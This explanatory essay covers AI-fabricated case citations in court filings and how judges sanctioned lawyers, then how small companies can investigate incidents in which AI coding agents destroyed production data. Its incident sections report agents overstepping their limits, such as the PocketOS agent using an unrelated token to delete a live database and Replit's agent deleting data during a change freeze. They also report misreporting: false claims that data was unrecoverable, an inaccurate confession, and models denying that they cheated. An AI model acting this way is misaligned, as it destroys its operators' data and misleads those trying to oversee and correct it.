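A lawyer who checks a citation only by case name can be falsely reassured. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, an Alabama case, a motion cited *United States v. Baker* for a point about exchanging evidence. A real case has that name, but it concerns a criminal sentence, and the citation number in the motion leads to another case.

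Newer models have not reliably solved the problem. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT's default models and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share of citations that were nonexistent or mismatched was around 25% for early models, fell to 1.23% in mid-2024, but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If errors were independent, a brief with 27 citations would have about a 28% chance of containing at least one error at the lowest rate, and about an 84% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. Models released since then may do better.

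Tools made for lawyers search a collection of real documents before they answer, which reduces errors but does not eliminate them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for such tools.

### What Damien Charlotin's database counts

Most figures on these cases come from a public list kept by Damien Charlotin, a lawyer who teaches in Paris. He includes a decision if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. He also includes some decisions where nobody confirmed that AI was involved, and he calls including them a judgment call.

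Vaquill (2026), a legal software vendor, analysed the list on 12 October 2026, when it held 2,184 cases. Of the 1,492 American cases, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Not every entry records a punishment. Only 116 of the 587 lawyer entries record a professional sanction, and 158 record a sum of money, with a median of $3,000. One entry, *Gharavi v. Google*, concerns a lawyer who took a nonexistent citation from Bloomberg Law. The judge found the mistake inadvertent and refused to impose sanctions.

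The database leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but barely mentioned. It rarely identifies the tool used, and only 117 of the lawyer entries name one. Social Science Space points out that the details of the data collection are not publicly documented. In *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, Charlotin told Bloomberg Government that he was adding five or six cases a day and that it was "starting to feel a bit too much". He has also developed a citation checker based on the database, so he has some stake in the problem getting attention. The database is useful for finding decisions and seeing how judges reason, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often AI-assisted filings go wrong.

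### Who paid when several people handled the filing

In the cases below, more than one person handled the filing, so the judges had to decide how to divide the blame.

In *Mata*, Castel held both lawyers responsible. LoDuca had trusted a colleague of more than 25 years, but that did not excuse him from checking what he signed. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty "jointly and severally" on the two lawyers and their firm, so the court could collect all of it from any of them. Above the Law reports that Castel also dismissed Mata's claim. Mata might have lost anyway, since the airline had argued from the start that he sued too late.

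The second case involved two large firms. Jackie Lacey was in a dispute with her insurer, State Farm, over documents it wanted to keep private. A lawyer at Ellis George used AI tools to outline a brief, then sent the outline to lawyers at K&L Gates without telling them he had used AI. They wrote and filed the brief based on it, and nobody at either firm checked the research. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist.

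Michael Wilner, a retired judge overseeing the dispute for the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), was at first persuaded, or at least intrigued, by the cases, and then tried to look them up. He ordered the two firms to pay $26,100 for his own fees and $5,000 towards State Farm's legal costs, a total of $31,100. He called the affair a "collective debacle" but did not penalize any individual lawyer, because he accepted their apologies as sincere. He also refused to order State Farm to hand over any documents, so Lacey lost the chance to get them even though she had done nothing wrong.

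Two months later, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama did the reverse in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025). The order concerns two motions that the firm Butler Snow filed for a former prisons commissioner. William Cranford drafted and signed them. Matthew Reeves, a partner, added five false citations from ChatGPT. Cranford checked the additions only for typing errors, because he did not normally check citations from his supervisors. William Lunsford, who led the group, briefly scanned one motion and never reviewed the other, but his name was on both.

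The judge publicly reprimanded all three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She did not fine them, because she thought modest fines had failed to deter other lawyers. She did not sanction the firm, which had warned its staff about AI in 2023 and required written permission and full checks for this kind of research. The client lost three of his lawyers, but the court let the firm file corrected motions.

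Two other lawyers' names were on the motions, and the judge released both. One was a junior who had received the drafts by email but had not worked on them, and Cranford had added the other's name by mistake. Lunsford had not written the motions either, but he was in charge of the work and had let Cranford use his name. He had also asked to skip the hearing before finding out how serious the problem was.

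Artigliere and Hamilton (2025), in *Reasonable or Overreach?*, question whether sanctions this harsh are justified when a fake citation typically does little substantive harm. They want courts to distinguish recklessness from honest mistakes. Butler Snow had similarly argued that real cases supported the same legal points. The judge called that "a stroke of pure luck" and would not reduce the sanction, because that would tempt lawyers who feel sure of their conclusion to skip checking their citations. She seems right about incentives, but her argument doesn't establish how large the penalty should be.

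The last two cases concern local counsel. American lawyers who take a case in a state where they aren't licensed usually need a local lawyer to join them. Local counsel may do little of the work, like a founder who approves a release without reading the code.

In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief that cited invented authorities. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The judge did not fine the third, the local counsel, who said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

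Local counsel fared much worse in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a dispute over an Oregon winery. According to Oregon Catalyst's *More AI Hallucinations in an Oregon Court*, Timothy Murphy argued that he had taken no part in the briefs and did not know he had to review them. The judge ordered him to pay 15% of the other side's legal fees, or $14,205.66. Stephen Brigandi, the lead lawyer, owed the remaining 85%, which Hoodline (2026) puts at $80,498.72, plus a $15,500 fine that the judge calculated from the number of fake citations and quotations. Together, the two lawyers owed $110,204.38.

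The client probably drafted the briefs with AI herself. The ABA Journal reports that the defendants accused her of this and that her lawyers offered no evidence against it. Vaquill explains that Rule 11 does not let a judge fine a represented client for bad legal arguments. The judge still dismissed her claims permanently because the evidence suggested that she had taken part, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026).

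| Case | Who drafted | Who signed or filed | Who paid | What the client lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata* | Schwartz, using ChatGPT | LoDuca | Both lawyers and the firm, $5,000 in total | The claim, which may have been too late anyway |
| *Lacey* | Ellis George (outline) and K&L Gates (brief) | K&L Gates | The two firms, $31,100 in total | The chance to get the insurer's documents |
| *Johnson* | Cranford, with citations added by Reeves | Cranford, with Lunsford's name included | Nobody, but the judge disciplined three lawyers | Three of his lawyers |
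| Delaware | Unclear | Unclear | Two lawyers, but not local counsel | Unclear |
| *Couvrette* | Probably the client | Apparently Brigandi | Brigandi, $95,998.72; Murphy, $14,205.66 | All her claims |

The judges divided the blame differently. Wilner made the firms pay and did not punish any individuals, while the Alabama judge disciplined individuals but not their firm. Part of the difference is legal. Rule 11, under which a firm normally shares the sanction, does not cover motions about exchanging evidence, so the Alabama judge had to use a power that requires something close to bad faith, and she found none on the firm's part. None of the judges accepted trust in whoever supplied the text as an excuse for not checking it.

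### How the lawyer's response changes the penalty

Castel wrote that if the lawyers in *Mata* had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca questioned the cases, "the record now would look quite different". Instead, LoDuca falsely told the court he was on vacation to get more time, and Schwartz sent in excerpts of the invented opinions. Castel based his finding of bad faith on conduct like this.

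Vaquill quotes two 2026 appeals court orders indicating that admitting fault and being candid might have reduced the lawyers' penalties. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed less if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the lawyers' motion to correct their errors did not disclose that they had used AI. The Ninth Circuit fined them $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The judges said that "lesser sanctions may have been warranted" if the motion had included the disclosure and an apology. For a sole practitioner, such a suspension could cost far more than the fine, because no colleague can take over the cases.

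In *People v. Crabill*, a 2023 disciplinary case in Colorado, the lawyer discovered the fake citations before a hearing, said nothing to the court, and then falsely blamed a legal intern. He was suspended for a year and a day, with 90 days to serve and the rest on hold during two years of probation. Blaming the software is unlikely to work much better. Schwartz told the court that ChatGPT had assured him its cases were real, but he changed his account of when he had asked it, which counted against him.

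In *After the Hallucination*, Feldman (2026) looked for the same pattern in 100 recent American cases involving lawyers from Charlotin's list. Nearly every serious error led to a serious consequence, whatever the lawyer did next. But serious consequences were much more common when lawyers gave misleading explanations, shifted blame or made further mistakes, and noticeably less common when they promptly admitted the error.

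This correlation doesn't prove that admitting an error reduces the penalty, because lawyers who own up quickly may also be the ones who made smaller mistakes. But a lawyer who corrects a citation before anyone complains may never appear in the database, so these cases could understate the benefit of acting early. The judges' statements about what they would have done are probably better evidence of causation.

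Law360's *Buchalter Won't Be Sanctioned For 'Hallucinated' AI Citations* (2025) reports that an Oregon federal judge imposed no sanction because the lawyers' remedial steps satisfied him. The three Butler Snow lawyers also admitted the problem and apologized, but their judge still removed them from the case.

A correction also has to be complete. After Wilner asked about two cases cited in the *Lacey* brief that he could not find, K&L Gates deleted those two and resubmitted the brief with about half a dozen other AI errors. Wilner thought this was perhaps the worst part of the affair. In *Couvrette*, the lawyers deleted fake cases but kept the legal claims that relied on them, and the judge called it a cover-up.

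Correcting too quickly can also make things worse. The State of Oregon describes a case in which the people who filed a petition admitted it contained fabrications, then less than 12 hours later filed another document that contained more. The court dismissed the whole proceeding.

Delay also adds to the bill. About 86% of the money in *Couvrette* was for the other side's legal fees, which keep growing as long as someone has to argue about the fake cases.

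### Why small practices appear so often

*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, by Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, examines which lawyers were getting caught. Pfefferkorn downloaded Charlotin's list in October 2025, kept the American cases that involved lawyers or paralegals, and removed three that did not belong. That left 114 cases, with orders from June 2023 to 7 October 2025. She read the orders to identify the lawyers, then looked up the size of each firm. She sometimes had to guess that a lawyer worked alone, for example from a firm name like "Law Office of Jane Smith".

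Some cases involved more than one firm, so there were 129 firms, including two government offices. Of these, 65 (50.4%) were solo practices and 51 (39.5%) had 2 to 25 lawyers. Only 11 firms were larger, and two of those, K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, had more than a thousand lawyers. The lawyer with the problem represented the plaintiff in 64 cases and the defendant in 35, and 15 cases fit neither label. The AI tool was named in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved ChatGPT. Five lawyers, all from solo or small practices, appeared in more than one case.

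The number of cases from small practices does not by itself show that their lawyers are more careless with AI, because most American lawyers in private practice work in them. In 2005, by the American Bar Foundation's count, about half worked alone and roughly another quarter worked in firms of 2 to 20. Compared with those figures, solo practitioners appear in the cases about as often as expected, small firms somewhat more often and large firms less often. The comparison is rough because the 2005 count is old and measures lawyers, while Pfefferkorn counted firms. Large firms also put several lawyers on one brief and have many lawyers who never go to court, so they would probably have fewer filings per lawyer even if everyone were equally careful.

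A bigger gap is that nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, so Pfefferkorn's data can't show whether solo practitioners or larger firms are caught at a higher rate. The data include 65 solo practices and 11 larger firms that were caught. If solo practitioners had filed 10,000 documents prepared with AI and larger firms had filed 1,000, the rates would be 0.65% and 1.1%, and the larger firms would look worse. If the document counts were reversed, solo practitioners would look far worse.

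Working alone could still plausibly raise the risk. Pfefferkorn mentions heavy caseloads, thin support and personal problems that compete for a lawyer's time. A small firm may also lack a good legal database, as Schwartz's did. The study found that most of the lawyers who got into trouble came from small practices, so advice on checking should work for someone with no assistant and a limited budget. But it doesn't establish that using AI is riskier in a small practice.

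### How well automated citation checkers work

An AI agent could do some of the checking that an assistant would do in a larger firm. To test this, Liu and colleagues built a set of 1,300 short legal texts. Most were excerpts from briefs filed before 2022, and the researchers introduced errors into half of these excerpts. The agents they tested could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions.

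An agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors (its recall), and 40.8% of its warnings were correct (its precision). Anthropic's Claude Code, using Opus 4.8, found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its warnings were correct.

In a document with ten errors, the GPT-5 agent would find about eight and raise about 12 false alarms, while Claude Code would find about six and raise about two. A sole practitioner should probably prefer the GPT-5 agent, because looking up the 12 genuine citations it wrongly flags might take an hour, while a single missed fake could lead to a sanction. The GPT-5 agent would still miss one or two of the ten errors, so a report with no flagged errors doesn't justify signing.

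The GPT-5 agent was good at catching altered quotations (95.2%) and fairly good at catching misstated holdings (83.2%), but it caught only 52.8% of wrong page numbers. Much of that weakness arises because free databases often lack the official page numbers, which commercial publishers control. These databases also lack some cases entirely. Of 132 genuine citations not found in CourtListener, the GPT-5 agent wrongly flagged 25% and the Gemini 2.5 Flash agent flagged 65.9%. A lawyer who can't afford a commercial database will therefore get more false alarms and have more trouble resolving them.

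These models are no longer the newest, and current ones may well do better. But the test was easier than real work in some ways, because it used short excerpts, while the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations. Still, the agents found over ten typing errors that human lawyers had left in the original briefs, so they can be useful even to someone who never drafts with AI.

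### A routine for one person

For a lawyer working alone, the checks could go like this:

1. **List every citation and quotation in the finished draft.** Include those that came from old briefs, colleagues or the client, since the false text in *Lacey* and *Johnson* came from other lawyers.
2. **Open each case in a legal database.** Look it up by number, and compare the name, court and year. Save a copy.
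3. **Read the passage.** Search for the exact words of any quotation, check the page number, and ask whether the case supports the sentence in the brief. Also check that no later court has overruled it.
4. **Run an automated checker,** and look up everything it flags.
5. **Freeze the text.** Anyone who adds a citation after this point, including the agent, sends that citation back to step 2.
6. **Sign and file the version that was checked.**

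At five minutes per citation, checking a brief with 27 citations would take two and a quarter hours. That may use up much of the time AI saved on the draft, so the lawyer should allow for it when agreeing on a deadline and a fee. The automated checker comes after the reading because a lawyer who has already seen its report may be tempted to skim. From January, lawyers in California will have to verify citations personally, so the checker can't replace the reading there.

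The lawyer should also decide in advance what to do if someone questions a citation:

1. **Tell the court and the other side immediately.** In *Lnu*, the Ninth Circuit said lawyers should also disclose the source of the error. If the full check will take another day, the lawyer can say so and give a date.
2. **Recheck the whole filing,** not just the citation that somebody noticed.
3. **Withdraw or correct it,** and remove any argument that depended on the fake case.
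4. **Have another lawyer read the correction.** An hour of a colleague's time is cheap compared with filing a second set of errors.
5. **Tell the client,** and give an accurate account of who did what.
6. **Check other recent filings.** Butler Snow hired an outside firm to check more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings. A sole practitioner could start with everything the same tool helped to draft.

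Much of this would also help the booking company's engineer when she approves agent-written code. A coding agent can ask for a software package that does not exist, and an attacker could register that name and publish malicious code under it. She should look up each new package in the official registry instead of asking the agent whether it is real. Her approval should apply to one exact version of the code, so any later change cancels it. When a customer reports a fault, she should search for the same mistake elsewhere in the code and tell other affected customers.

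The reading step carries over less well to code, because a lawyer can compare a citation with the original, but new code usually has no correct version to compare it with. Code that looks right can still fail when it processes an unusual record, such as a pupil enrolled at two schools. The engineer therefore has to run the code on realistic data and release it to one or two schools first. She also has no opposing lawyer with a reason to look for her mistakes, so a mistake may go unnoticed until a teacher finds an empty classroom.

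## Investigating an incident when the investigator also ran the agent

When a teacher finds an empty classroom, the booking company first has to restore the lessons, then find out why they disappeared. Software companies usually investigate with a post-mortem, a written account of an incident, its causes and the changes that follow. At the booking company, the engineer who built and ran the agent would also have to write the post-mortem.

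### How a blameless post-mortem works

Many software companies follow a "blameless" method that John Allspaw described in 2012 while working at Etsy, an online marketplace. According to *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made*, Etsy engineers who caused a problem gave a detailed account, without fear of punishment, of what they did, its effects, and what they had expected and assumed. Some also emailed the whole company about a mistake so that nobody would repeat it.

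On his blog, Kitchen Soap, Allspaw (2013) calls failure "a foregone conclusion" in complex systems, so a company will always have mistakes to learn from. In *Article by John Allspaw on Blameless Postmortems in Etsy with key takeaway*, matkosoric thinks that when a company punishes people for mistakes, engineers trust their managers less and stop sharing details. In his view, managers then know less about how people really do the work, weaknesses stay hidden, and more errors follow.

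Google's *Postmortem Culture* asks investigators to identify what contributed to an incident without blaming any person or team. It also advises deciding in advance which events require a post-mortem, such as any loss of data or a failure of monitoring. That advice is especially useful in a small company, where the engineer who ran the agent would otherwise decide whether her own mistake deserves an inquiry. Google says that, in its experience, blameless post-mortems lead to more reliable systems, but this is the experience of one very large company rather than a comparison of firms with and without the method.

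Critics object that blameless post-mortems can excuse careless people. In *SRE book notes*, bitmaybewise summarizes Google's version as assuming that everyone involved had good intentions. But an engineer can mean well and still ignore three warnings in a row, and a customer who lost a month's bookings may reasonably want someone to acknowledge that.

Defenders reply that giving a full account is a form of accountability. Code for America's *From Accident to Investment* calls it "forward-looking accountability", and *Blameless postmortems*, a training text, says a "just culture" balances safety and accountability. The Friday Deploy's *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?* adds that teams still have to talk about people's mistakes and then look for the reasons behind them.

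This reply works well for honest mistakes but less well for someone who keeps breaking a rule they understand. A company can handle both by promising not to punish anyone for what they honestly disclose about a mistake, while dealing separately with deliberate or repeated breaches. The promise doesn't bind customers or courts, although judges have often treated lawyers more leniently when they were promptly candid.

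### When one person is operator, witness, investigator and owner

Etsy had trained facilitators to run its post-mortems. One of them, who taught the company's facilitation class for three years, wrote LeadDev's *5 takeaways from running 50 postmortems* (2024). A facilitator can ask the operator what was on the screen at a given moment without already knowing the answer. An operator who investigates alone already knows how the incident ended, and may "remember" a warning sign that only became obvious later.

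The promise not to punish, which can reassure an employee that her job is safe, also means less to a sole owner, whose customers may still leave or sue. The owner may also have made the decision that mattered most, such as not paying for separate backups, and then has to criticize that decision in her own post-mortem.

Investigating an agent you ran yourself can distort the findings in either direction. An owner who is afraid of losing customers may put all the blame on a vendor. Another may feel so guilty that they accept the blame and stop investigating, without asking why one command could do so much damage. In early 2026, two founders lost their live databases to AI agents and published accounts that blamed opposite parties.

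### DataTalks.Club: one inventory for two projects

DataTalks.Club runs free online courses for people who work with data. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, managed the course platform alone. On 26 February 2026, he was moving a new project's website to the cloud service Amazon Web Services (AWS) with the help of Anthropic's agent Claude Code. His post *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, in his newsletter Alexey On Data, describes what went wrong.

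The accident involved a tool called Terraform. An engineer writes down which servers, databases and networks should exist, and Terraform creates or deletes them to match. It lists what it manages in a state file. The command "terraform destroy" deletes everything listed in that file.

1. Grigorev told the agent to add the new site to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform. The agent advised him to keep them separate. He overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.
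2. He had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. With no inventory, Terraform assumed that nothing existed and began to create everything again. The long list of new resources made him suspicious, and he stopped the process, but some duplicates already existed.
3. He asked the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those.
4. Meanwhile, he copied his Terraform folder from the old computer and told the agent about it, so that it could compare the two. The agent unpacked the folder, and the old state file, which listed the real course platform, replaced the new one. Grigorev didn't notice.
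5. The agent wrote that it could not finish the job that way and would run "terraform destroy", which would be "cleaner and simpler". This sounded logical to Grigorev, and he didn't stop it.
6. At about 11 p.m. the command deleted the platform's database, servers and network. AWS deleted the automatic backups along with the database.

The database held two and a half years of students' homework and projects. Grigorev upgraded to a faster support plan, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. AWS staff found a backup that he could not see in his account, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

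Grigorev wrote, "This incident was my fault," explaining that he had relied too much on the agent and on backups he had never fully tested. He turned on deletion protection, put backups where Terraform could not reach them, and moved the state file to shared online storage. He also built a nightly job that restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query to check that it works, and he stopped letting agents run Terraform commands.

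Rootly's later interview with Grigorev, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, differs from the newsletter in some details. Grigorev says he was running the agent in a mode that skips permission prompts, which would explain why it started creating resources while he was still reading the plan. He also says he had told it not to touch the live system and to show him a list before deleting anything. In the newsletter, the agent announces that it will run "terraform destroy" and Grigorev lets it, but in the interview, it suggests the command and he agrees.

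The main sequence of events is the same in both versions. But his share of the fault depends partly on whether he approved the command or merely failed to object, and nobody else was there to confirm which happened. The agent's log would be better evidence than either account.

In the interview, Grigorev also explains why one command could delete so much. He worked alone, so he had seen no point in giving the test and live versions of his platform separate Terraform setups. After the accident he considered using a separate AWS account for the new project, but later decided it was too much overhead for one person. He doesn't blame Claude, and says the real problem was a process that let the agent reach the live system.

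### PocketOS and Railway: one deletion, two accounts

PocketOS sells software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted its live database. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published this account the next day:

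1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match.
2. It looked for another credential and found a token in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
3. The token also permitted much more, including deleting stored data.
4. The agent used the token to send one request to Railway, the company that hosted the database. The request told Railway to delete a volume, which is a virtual disk. The volume held the live data, and Railway's system deleted it without asking for confirmation. This took nine seconds.
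5. The backups on the same volume disappeared too. The newest copy that Crane could find was three months old.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to pick up rental cars, but the rental businesses that used PocketOS had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane blamed "systemic failures" at two vendors. Cursor had advertised safeguards against destructive actions that didn't work, and Railway had issued a token with unlimited permissions, deleted data on a single request and kept the backups on the same disk as the data. Crane's post ends with five demands, all directed at vendors. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that many readers thought PocketOS's own errors could be just as much to blame.

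Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the main facts. The token was valid, and the deletion took effect immediately, even though customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it.

The two accounts disagree about the token and the backups. Crane wrote that every Railway token had complete access. According to Abdelwahab, customers could already create tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but the option wasn't obvious and the easiest route produced a token for the whole account. Both may be largely right, because an option that customers are unlikely to find gives them little protection.

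Railway's account of the backups fits the outcome better. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster copies off-site. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's 27 April announcement that Railway had recovered the data. Crane could not have known this on the Saturday, because more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not say whether recovery was possible. A company in this position has to tell its customers straight away what it knows, but it can wait for the vendor's answer before making findings about the cause.

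Railway then changed its system so that every deletion waits 48 hours. Its account is not neutral either. Much of the post promotes Railway's own tools for agents, and Railway says that with one of them "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue", which is a strong claim to make about any tool. The post also doesn't discuss why PocketOS kept a powerful token where an agent could read it, or why it had no recent backup with another company.

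| | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Delete only the duplicate resources | Carry out a routine task in the test environment |
| Credential | AWS access that reached the live platform | A token for managing web domains that gave access to the whole Railway account |
| Missed warning | The agent's advice to keep the projects separate | A line in Railway's documentation saying that wiping a volume deletes its backups |
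| Who could have stopped it | Grigorev, who saw the agent's plan to run the command | Nobody in those nine seconds. Earlier, PocketOS could have kept the token away from the agent, and Railway could have delayed deletions |
| Whom the founder blamed | Himself | Cursor and Railway |
| What changed | Grigorev protected the database, separated and tested his backups, and stopped agents from running Terraform | Railway delayed all deletions by 48 hours and began reviewing how it presents token permissions |

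The conditions in the two cases were very similar, although one founder's conclusions point to human error and the other's to vendor failure. In both, the agent could reach the live system while doing a job that didn't require that access, the backups were lost with the database, and the company got its data back only because the vendor had a copy the company couldn't see.

Taking the blame also isn't always more useful. Grigorev's changes protect DataTalks.Club, while the change that followed Crane's complaint protects every Railway customer. But Crane's list would have helped PocketOS more if it had included something for PocketOS to do.

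### Replit's apology and Amazon's "user error"

An earlier case involved Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. In July 2025, Fortune reported that an agent made by the coding company Replit had deleted a live database he was using, even though he had declared a freeze on all changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating test databases from live ones automatically, improved its tools for undoing changes and started work on a planning-only mode for the agent.

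Amazon has far more people to investigate an incident than a small organization does, but outsiders have still disputed its findings. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a *Financial Times* report that engineers caused a 13-hour outage in December 2025 by letting Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes by itself. The agent reportedly had an operator's permissions, and no rule required a second person to review its changes.

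Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. But an engineer's mistake and an agent's action can both be causes of the same outage. Amazon also made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which addresses a weakness in its process that "user error" doesn't describe.

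A second dispute followed a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. Amazon said that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and that only one involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed bad advice the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. But *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before the meeting due to discuss it.

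Outsiders can't tell whether the person who removed it was correcting a mistake or protecting the company's reputation. The booking company's engineer could easily do the same, so she should keep every dated draft of her post-mortem.

### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

After the deletion at PocketOS, Crane asked the agent to explain it. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, had not checked, and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane presented this as a confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised some skepticism because some of the details came from the chatbot itself.

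A language model writes an explanation like any other text, by continuing what it has been given. When the user asked what had happened, that text contained the agent's rules, its commands, the disastrous result and the unhappy user's question. An apology that lists broken rules is a likely continuation, whatever led to the deletion. The model can usually report its commands fairly accurately if they are still in the text, but it has no similar record of the computation that produced them. Any reasoning the agent wrote down before it acted is better evidence because the question could not have influenced it, though this reasoning may also be incomplete.

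In the PocketOS case, the agent confessed to breaking a rule that, as worded, didn't cover what it had done. The rule it quoted prohibits destructive commands in *git*, a tool for tracking versions of code, but the agent had deleted a disk through a hosting company's system. An investigator who took the confession at face value might rewrite the rule and leave the token where it was. The confession also omits the token's excessive permissions and the location of the backups, which did much to turn a bad guess into a disaster.

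Trusting the agent's account can make the damage worse. Replit's agent told Lemkin he could not undo the deletion, but he tried anyway and recovered the data. He later said he should have challenged the agent.

Agents' apologies also sound much alike from one incident to the next. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes and then apologized. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes an agent that deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes and blamed its "own carelessness". Carelessness could describe almost any accident, so the word doesn't help an investigator choose between causes. Agents can also refuse to admit fault, like the models that would not admit to cheating in the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

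A confession can still suggest what to check. The PocketOS agent wrote that nobody had asked it to delete anything, which Crane could confirm from the conversation. It wrote that it had not read Railway's documentation, which the log of its actions should show. It also raised the possibility that the test and live environments shared the volume, which Railway's settings would show. Its claim that it "guessed" cannot be directly confirmed.

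The booking company's engineer could learn more about the cause by rebuilding the situation on a test system with a harmless token, then running the agent 20 times with the original rules and 20 times with stricter ones. If it used the token in six runs with the old rules and five with the new, she would have little reason to think that the wording mattered. If she also tested storing the token elsewhere and the agent never used it, moving the token would be a better fix.

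### What published incidents leave out

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how organizations respond to AI incidents. It used an AI model to extract what people did after the incidents in 9,705 entries from three public databases, based on one news article per entry. It found a response in about 6,900 entries. Investigations were the most common type, appearing in 30% to 43% of the classified entries, depending on the database. Restrictions on the system appeared in 20% to 25%, and open denial or refusal to act in only 3.3% to 4.4%.

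The figure for denial is probably too low because, as Popchanovska and colleagues point out, a company that stays silent rarely generates an article. News outlets also cover lawsuits and fines more than quiet repairs. The study counts announcements as well as completed actions, and it didn't test whether any response prevented another incident. It therefore shows that organizations often say they are investigating, but not whether they investigate well or whether investigating helps.

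The PocketOS case shows that a single report can leave out important facts. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in one of the three databases, records "significant data loss" but doesn't mention that Railway recovered the data. It also lists real estate as an affected industry, though PocketOS mainly serves car rental firms.

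The incidents that become public are also unusual. Grigorev teaches and writes a newsletter, so he had an audience and a professional reason to share the lesson. Crane wanted answers from Railway and invited reporters to get in touch. A business with no following, or one that fears its customers' reaction, may publish nothing.

Well-known cases may make recovery look easier than it is. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer whose business teaches science to children asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. The customer was told that the cases were very different, because this data had been deleted with a command inside the database, not by deleting the volume. In *Database Recovery*, another customer, persone950, got an automated answer that Railway doesn't recover data lost through users' own actions.

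### A post-mortem procedure for one engineer

Google advises organizations new to post-mortems to start with a very basic procedure. The booking company could begin by listing the events that require a post-mortem, such as lost data, a refund to the wrong customer or any time somebody has to stop the agent. After that, seven steps should be enough.

1. **Stop the agent and save the evidence.** The engineer disables its keys before she asks it anything, because an agent that keeps trying to repair the damage may add to it. She copies the logs, the conversation, the agent's instructions and the permissions of each key. She also asks the vendor straight away whether it has a hidden copy of the data.
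2. **Write down what she remembers.** She does this the same day, before reading the logs, and includes what she believed at each point. "I thought the key could only read records" is easy to forget once she knows it was wrong.
3. **Build a timeline.** Each line gives a time, an event and a source, which can be a system log, a person's memory or the agent's explanation. Where they conflict, she keeps both versions and says so.
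4. **List the causes.** For each condition, she asks whether the loss would still have happened, or been as bad, without it. She tests the answer where she can, and otherwise marks it as a guess.
5. **Bring in an outside reader.** An engineer from another small company could do this in about three hours, in exchange for the same favour later. The reader gets the saved evidence as well as the draft, with customers' personal details removed, and adds a signed note on anything the evidence doesn't support. The founder should read the draft too, but can't be the outside reader, because the founder's own decisions may be among the causes.
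6. **Decide on fault separately.** The founder and the outside reader write this page after the list of causes is complete. They ask what each person knew, what their job required, and whether they had the time and authority to do it. The reader alone writes the part about the founder. In a one-person business, the reader writes the whole page.
7. **Assign the repairs.** Each one gets an owner, a date and a test. The outside reader checks a month later that they happened.

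Steps 4 and 6 are separate because some causes are nobody's fault and some faults don't cause the loss. If the booking company's agent deleted a term's lessons while releasing a new version, the findings might look like this:

| What the inquiry found | Did it contribute to the loss? | Was anyone at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's key could delete live records | Yes. A narrower key would have blocked the deletion | Partly the engineer, who knew this, and partly the founder, who refused her two more days to fix it |
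| The backups used the same login as the database | Yes. The agent's command deleted both | The founder, who had turned down a separate account to save $20 a month |
| The hosting company deleted the data immediately | Yes. A 48-hour delay would have saved it | Unclear. The company should ask the vendor to change this either way |
| The engineer had skipped that week's log review | No. The logs showed nothing unusual before the deletion | The engineer, who had agreed to do it |
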